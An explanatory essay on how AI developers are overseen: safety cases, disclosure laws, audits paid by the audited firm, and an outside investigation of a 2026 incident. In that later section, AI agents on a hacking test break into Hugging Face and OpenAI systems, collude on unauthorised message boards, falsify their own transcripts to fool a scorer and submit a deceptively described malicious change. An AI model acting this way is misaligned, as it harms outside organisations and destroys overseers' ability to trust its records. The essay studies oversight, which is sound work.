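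Clymer and colleagues use the term "risk case" differently. In their proposal, the developer still writes the safety case, and a team of outside experts submits a risk case against it, which puts the AI system "on trial". Both sides would exchange several rounds of argument before the regulator decides. Regulators could fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

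A team whose whole task was to point out gaps might well have seen that 40 percent of the Nimrod's hazards were open. It would have more trouble with the fortieth test. Without the developer's logs or permission to test the model, the team could say only that the safety case doesn't cover requests spread over several conversations. That objection would still help, because the developer would have to answer it and could no longer let the regulator assume that the subject had never come up.

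Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and others reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections are a good reason not to treat risk cases as an established method. They are weaker evidence against a contest between two teams, which Haddon-Cave's recommendations did not include.

Feakins and colleagues' broader criticism of AI safety cases is more convincing. They argue that developers start many of these cases only after finishing the model. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer that relies on tests at the end is in effect claiming that it looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example in which the claim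 that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such a safety case may be what Haddon-Cave calls "paper safety".

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the risk that asking people to build an argument for safety may also encourage motivated reasoning. The article also quotes Joshua Clymer, who says the exercise helps people better understand how to reduce AI risks. Both effects are plausible, and a critic outside the company would be useful in either case.

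AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, as Feakins and colleagues note, and OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them too. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. This partly answers the complaint that safety cases start too late, and it means that a model stays in research unless reviewers approve the move. But OpenAI both makes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, so the reviewers have to look for faults in a product that their employer wants to sell.

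### What developers must disclose by law

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation. The main disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish or submit certain information, but do not make them wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

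California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes what the Carnegie report calls a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own methods of managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods. Government bodies may then check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice.

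| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Main documents | Safety framework; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework | Safety framework; report on each of the most capable models |
| Who receives them | The public (framework); the state's Office of Emergency Services (summaries) | The public | The EU's AI Office |
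| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A *safety framework* sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks. Each company writes its own, so it strongly influences which tests readers expect to see. A vague promise to test "hacking assistance" has the same weakness as a vague item on a regulator's list of required tests. But the laws make it riskier for a company to abandon a published promise, because anyone can compare it with what the company later reports.

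The rules are even vaguer about models that companies use internally, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* California requires quarterly summaries of the risks, and the EU code calls for a description of how a company has used a model and expects to use it, but neither specifies which facts to include. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions, such as what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. An official could see immediately if a company had skipped one. Some answers would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so Charnock and colleagues would give the details to regulators or trusted third parties and publish only summaries.

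The fines also differ in how well they deter concealment. By the reasoning applied earlier to missing chemical studies, a company that considers only money will hide an incident unless its chance of being caught is at least *C*/(*C* + *F*), where *C* is the cost of disclosure and *F* is the fine. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $50 million in delays and lost customers, and it would bear this cost anyway if caught. A $1 million fine would then deter concealment only if the chance of being caught were at least 98 percent. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which would deter concealment if that chance were at least about 8 percent. These figures assume the maximum fine in each case and leave out the damage to a company's reputation when someone else reveals what it hid.

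*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends disclosure laws against the objection that governments should wait for better evidence of harm. It argues that companies control much of that evidence and disclose it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. A government that waits for evidence may therefore need a disclosure law to get it.

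### A breach that took months to report

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

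At least two months passed before the government knew, far longer than any deadline in the table. But those deadlines probably would not have helped, because California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. An intrusion with minor effects would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in that way.

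The deadlines also start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report late without breaking the rule. Even a prompt report might not have reached the people whose portal the agent entered, because in California the reports go to state officials.

A rule better suited to this case would require developers to notify, within days, the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, however small the damage seems. The owner could then judge the damage for itself. Developers would object that they would have to report many trivial errors, but each owner would receive only the reports about its own systems.

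OpenAI had itself disclosed 19 other cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Readers can't tell from the list whether OpenAI has reported everything it knows, as with Milgrom's salesman.

### Regulators ask for more

Regulators can demand information beyond what companies choose to report. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the European Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concerned two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging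 Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the office sent the requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

The AI Office can ask such questions without first showing that a model is dangerous, so it avoids the catch-22 that held up the EPA's requests for chemical tests. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring a request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that left the fortieth test out of its reply would therefore risk a fine for the omission if the office found out.

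The Commission can also evaluate models itself, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. These powers let the Commission reverse a release, but only if it acts. Their reach is also uncertain, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In late November, the Commission was still questioning the two companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

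The United States has no equivalent federal AI law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry it covers. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas (binding demands for evidence) to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

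State disclosure laws may make the FTC's work easier, because investigators can compare the promises in a company's published safety framework with its internal records. Testimony can also expose an omission that documents would not. An investigator can ask an executive under oath whether the company ran any tests whose results it has not handed over, and an executive who knows of such a test must disclose it or lie.

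## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited firm

A regulator without the time or staff to question executives or test models can require companies to hire someone for a *third-party audit*, a check by a body that is neither the company nor the regulator. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so the auditor has a reason to please the company. A field experiment in India measured how much this arrangement distorts the audit reports that the regulator receives.

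### Factories just within the limit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

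*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and most plants in the study made textiles, so auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

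The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. The auditors reported that 93 percent of ordinary plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

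Some plants were much cleaner than their audits reported, apparently because it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a number just under the limit than to take and document a very low reading. An official looking at one such report would see nothing odd, but anyone who plotted all of them would see the readings cluster just under the limit. Plants cleaning up just enough to comply could also produce that cluster, but the engineers' measurements ruled out that explanation.

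### Four changes tested together

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
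- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
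| How much more often auditors than engineers found a plant within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the reformed plants also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Part of this gap is due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

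The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern, since plants seem to have responded to honest audits where they expected the regulator to act on the results. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

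The reform did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. In both groups, roughly three in ten filed nothing. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that, among plants under the ordinary rules, especially dirty ones were choosing not to file.

The experiment is therefore much better evidence about deceptive disclosure than about incomplete disclosure. Auditors in Gujarat had to report a fixed set of pollutants in a standard format, so a missing reading would have been visible. Such re-checks would not reveal the fortieth test in the AI example.

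### Which change deserves the credit

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the reforms but not the effect of each one. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. They have some evidence on accuracy pay, because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the new pay began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change between the two years could have contributed.

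A simple calculation, not taken from the study, suggests why the parts may need one another. An auditor who cares only about money will file a false clean report if

*qR* + *s* > *bL*.

Here *R* is the value of future work from the plant, and *q* is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing that work. The auditor saves *s* by not measuring. Someone repeats the measurement with probability *b*, and the auditor loses *L* if caught.

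Random assignment reduces *q* to about zero because the plant no longer chooses its auditor. It does not change *s*, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at about 26,000 rupees per plant. If *b* is 20 percent, the auditor must expect to lose at least 130,000 rupees when caught, nearly three times the audit fee. Without re-checks, *b* is zero, and an auditor could take a higher fee without changing its reports.

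The accuracy bonus alone would not have been enough either. An auditor who dropped from the top pay band to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the cost of measuring. Auditors probably also worried about losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over a period longer than two years, for instance if the engineers started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

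### A hiring law that employers can opt out of

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use software to score or rank job applicants to hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the *impact ratio* is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It relies on publicity, on the theory that applicants will avoid biased employers and employers will choose fairer software.

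In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents, as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city's jurisdiction had posted audits, about the same rate as in the full group.

The figures don't establish that almost every employer was breaking the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program and only one be covered, depending on how each describes its decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result *null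 compliance*, because an investigator who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

Suppose 5 percent of employers post audits. If only those employers use covered software, they are all obeying the law. If 50 percent of employers use it, nine in ten users are breaking the law, and these violators make up 47 percent of the employers that post nothing. Employers' websites look the same in both cases, so the public can't tell from them which one is true.

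Some employers probably have innocent reasons for their silence. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using such tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. An adverse inference from silence would therefore also punish employers that have no software to audit.

The audits that employers do post may also give too favourable a picture of hiring tools. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Consumer Reports notes that forthcoming research suggested many hiring tools fall below that threshold, which led the researchers to suspect that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones. Lawyers may even recommend withholding bad results, because the maximum fine comes to $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help applicants bring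 a much more expensive discrimination claim.

This resembles the selective publication of antidepressant trials, except that here no agency holds the full set for comparison. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected all 116 public audits they knew of up to early November 2024, and report extensive difficulty finding them and extracting the data.

Employers may not have all the evidence, because most lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the program's inner workings. The law places its duties on employers because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

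### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company. The low number is weak evidence of how employers behave, because a rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application, let alone whether the score counted for more than the interview.

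People who did try to complain could easily fail. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. Of the test calls its staff made to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

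The department also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data behind the audit. Nobody has confirmed all 17, but the gap suggests the department was missing problems in documents it already had. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

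Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tried it. The department replied that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department had mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any.

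The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer checks of posted audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had listed. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so an employer that posts nothing still runs little risk of being penalized.

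Employers who expect stricter enforcement may also try to shield evidence from disclosure. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, suggests that they consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege. Such a review could lead an employer to fix a biased tool, but the employer could also refuse to disclose a finding of bias, as Workday refused to disclose the audits its lawyers had directed.

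### How much an AI audit could rule out

The largest AI companies already let outside groups test some of their models, usually under contracts negotiated case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more regular system, in which private auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. They would examine the company as a whole as well as its models, because an auditor who sees a public model behave well learns little about a riskier one that only the company's staff use.

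Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
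| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The models' internal workings; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

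Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought only the first was achievable immediately. They expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the others might be feasible in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

At the first level, an auditor would find the weakness exposed by the fortieth test only by thinking of the same attack. At the second, the auditor could ask for a sample of the developer's test logs. If the developer listed all forty tests and the auditor picked ten at random, the chance of including the fortieth would be 25 percent. If the developer left the fortieth off the list, the chance would be zero, and an auditor at this level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

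The third level would offer a much better chance, because the auditor could interview the dozen employees who know about the test and read internal messages about safety. Auditors at this level would also check the company's computer use for undisclosed large training runs. That check would probably not reveal the fortieth test, since a hundred attempts at misuse take very little computing power.

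A company could refuse an auditor's request for access. If it refused without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do, and the company could take the dispute to arbitration. As in a lawsuit, this procedure has no effect on a log that nobody has thought to request.

The auditor would give the full report to the company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators. Other government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor has certified as fair. The hospitals and other outsiders with the strongest reason to look for omissions would therefore see only the summary. At the third level and above, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the auditor's work, somewhat as the engineers did in Gujarat.

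At the second level, auditors would also compare the model they tested with the one customers use. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI company could similarly give auditors a version with stricter safeguards than the one it sells.

### From voluntary audits to a legal duty

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure instead.

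A missing audit should be easier to interpret in Illinois than in New York City. Few companies develop frontier models, so an official could keep a short list of them. The duty also falls on the developer, whereas New York's depends on how each employer describes its hiring decisions. But the official would still not know whether a completed audit was reliable. Gujarat's ordinary audits were unreliable even though they were compulsory and annual.

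The European Union's code of practice for AI developers leaves more room for argument. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, at least if they can find qualified assessors. This exception is sensible while qualified assessors are rare, but it also lets a company give a plausible reason for having no outside evaluation, which a regulator would have to investigate before drawing any conclusion.

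### Who should pay

There are good arguments for making AI companies pay for their own audits. The work is expensive and few people can do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety assessors employ only a few hundred full-time staff who focus on frontier AI. Philanthropists fund some of this work, but can't be expected to pay for regular audits of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

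Companies also have reasons to want to choose their auditor. An expert in biological weapons may be little use for testing defences against hackers, and a new auditor has to spend time learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that when learning a client's business takes a lot of work, it may be better to assign an auditor for several years. They also mention some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so clients do not always favour lenient auditors.

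That reward was too small to keep most of Gujarat's auditors honest, and the problem also exists outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An auditor can soften a report without lying, by describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement or by stopping testing a little early.

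Some safeguards would reduce this pressure without changing who pays. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and want staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for an auditor who accepts weaker terms. Rules in other industries often limit the share of fees an auditor can earn from one client to 10 or 15 percent. A specialist auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would earn 20 percent from each, so it would need either a looser limit or other clients.

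Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the third level and above. They mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources, but do not choose among them. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before companies and auditors became used to the present arrangement.

A levy would answer much of the argument on both sides, because the companies would still bear the cost but could not withhold payment from an auditor who reported bad news. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea only indirectly, since its central fund was raised for the study. It also had dozens of audit firms to assign. If only two or three groups can test an AI model for a particular danger, a regulator assigning auditors at random has few to draw from, and the group that repeats the work may be the auditor's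 closest collaborator.

Even if AI companies didn't pay their assessors, they could still reward leniency by granting access to the next model, which outside assessors need and companies can usually refuse. In the formula above, *R* includes the value of that access, so even an assessor who takes no money from the company may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. An independent fund would work better if assessors also had a legal right of access that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

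## The outside investigation at OpenAI and the move to embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated an incident at OpenAI on terms that left the company in control of much of the evidence. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies called for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems or staff.

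### Who held the evidence

Hugging Face had records of what happened on its own servers and published a technical timeline, in which it reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. As the victim, it had good reason to expose anything OpenAI left out. But OpenAI held the agents' instructions, messages and written reasoning.

OpenAI gave its own account in a statement on its website, a talk at the Black Hat security conference and a later report. In the talk, it disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that agents had compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

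On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August and describes the terms in detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions.

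Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The question was worth asking, but OpenAI could also expect the test to get some of the blame.

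OpenAI chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems on 26 June. Checking that claim was outside the investigators' remit. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not test the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

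The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and also adjusted emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

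### Checking for missing records

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first provided about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could show how agents took part but not how many knew of the attack and stayed out.

The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out what was missing. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they held about 1,300 transcripts. With the added data, Wijk and colleagues could report that 533 agents were active on the board before the attack and that more than 90 percent of them quickly joined it.

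They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Some transcripts broke off early or had short gaps, so they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity.

This check worked because the message board showed which agents had been present, much as the FDA's records showed which antidepressant trials had taken place. The check is better at finding large gaps than small ones. If one of 1,200 agents were missing and it had posted an average number of messages, a sample of 100 messages would include any of its messages only about 8 percent of the time. The board's data also came from OpenAI. The company estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the agents'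 unauthorised messages on the system they were misusing, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not examine carefully.

### What the investigators could and could not answer

About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not intend to sell. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they were generally inclined to help other agents and expected the research on cheating to be useful to them.

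Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. Most of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting around this check. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

The agreed questions left out much of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems fell outside the dates the investigation covered. Wijk and colleagues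 state these limits clearly and early, but someone who hears only that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume they covered all of it.

### Records too long to read, some of them false

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some falsifications by the agent that had set up the message board. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. When agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people.

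Perfect tampering would leave no trace. The investigators argue that if agents had managed it, some transcripts should show attempts more sophisticated than the crude tests but short of perfect forgery, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, although a search that missed some crude cases might also miss more sophisticated ones.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. Even if honest, that assurance covers only what OpenAI did with the records, not what the agents had already done to them. An overseer who relies on an AI model's logs therefore has to consider possible deception by both the company and the model.

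The other weakness was the amount of material. The three investigators had six days to examine the 1,300 transcripts. If each transcript contained 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), a modest figure for this set, the total would be about 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish them.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One agent overlooked a large part of the data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

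The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

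The investigators found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed. They read carefully, but there was so much material that they could read only a few excerpts, most of which the model had chosen. Milgrom's buyer, who has time for only some of the salesman's facts, at least knows which way the salesman wants to mislead. The investigators did not have that advantage, because GPT-5.6 Sol's errors could have made the agents look either more innocent or more impressive than they were.

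Wijk and colleagues defend using the model because nobody could have done the work in the time available without it, and they say that better prompts reduced some of the errors. Investigators could also use a model from another developer, if OpenAI allowed one on its premises. As with auditing agents, they could plant falsified transcripts to measure what the model misses. Reading a small random sample in full would give them some idea of what the model's selections leave out.

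### From approval to redaction

The August terms gave the outsiders more freedom than earlier contracts had. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with outside assessors. An assessor had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract treated both the assessor's work and the agreement's terms as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay its assessors but never made payment depend on the results.

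In June 2026, two weeks before the attack began, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. For that evaluation, OpenAI had provided the final version of the model and a version without some of its safeguards, but not the unreleased model that made up most of the attackers.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that some of the worst risks come from models that companies use only internally. The danger can also depend on a company's procedures, for instance whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

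In September, after details of the attack had become public, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Six days later came AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

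- Evaluators should keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
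- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

The signatories accept that a company may redact trade secrets, customers' data and details that would endanger security or the public. They want redaction to have a time limit and to serve only those purposes. OpenAI's own principles, published on 22 September, include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but much less for a finding that the company's monitoring is poor, because customers and regulators may need to know that while it is still true.

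### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and the groups have disclosed about their work.

| Group | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
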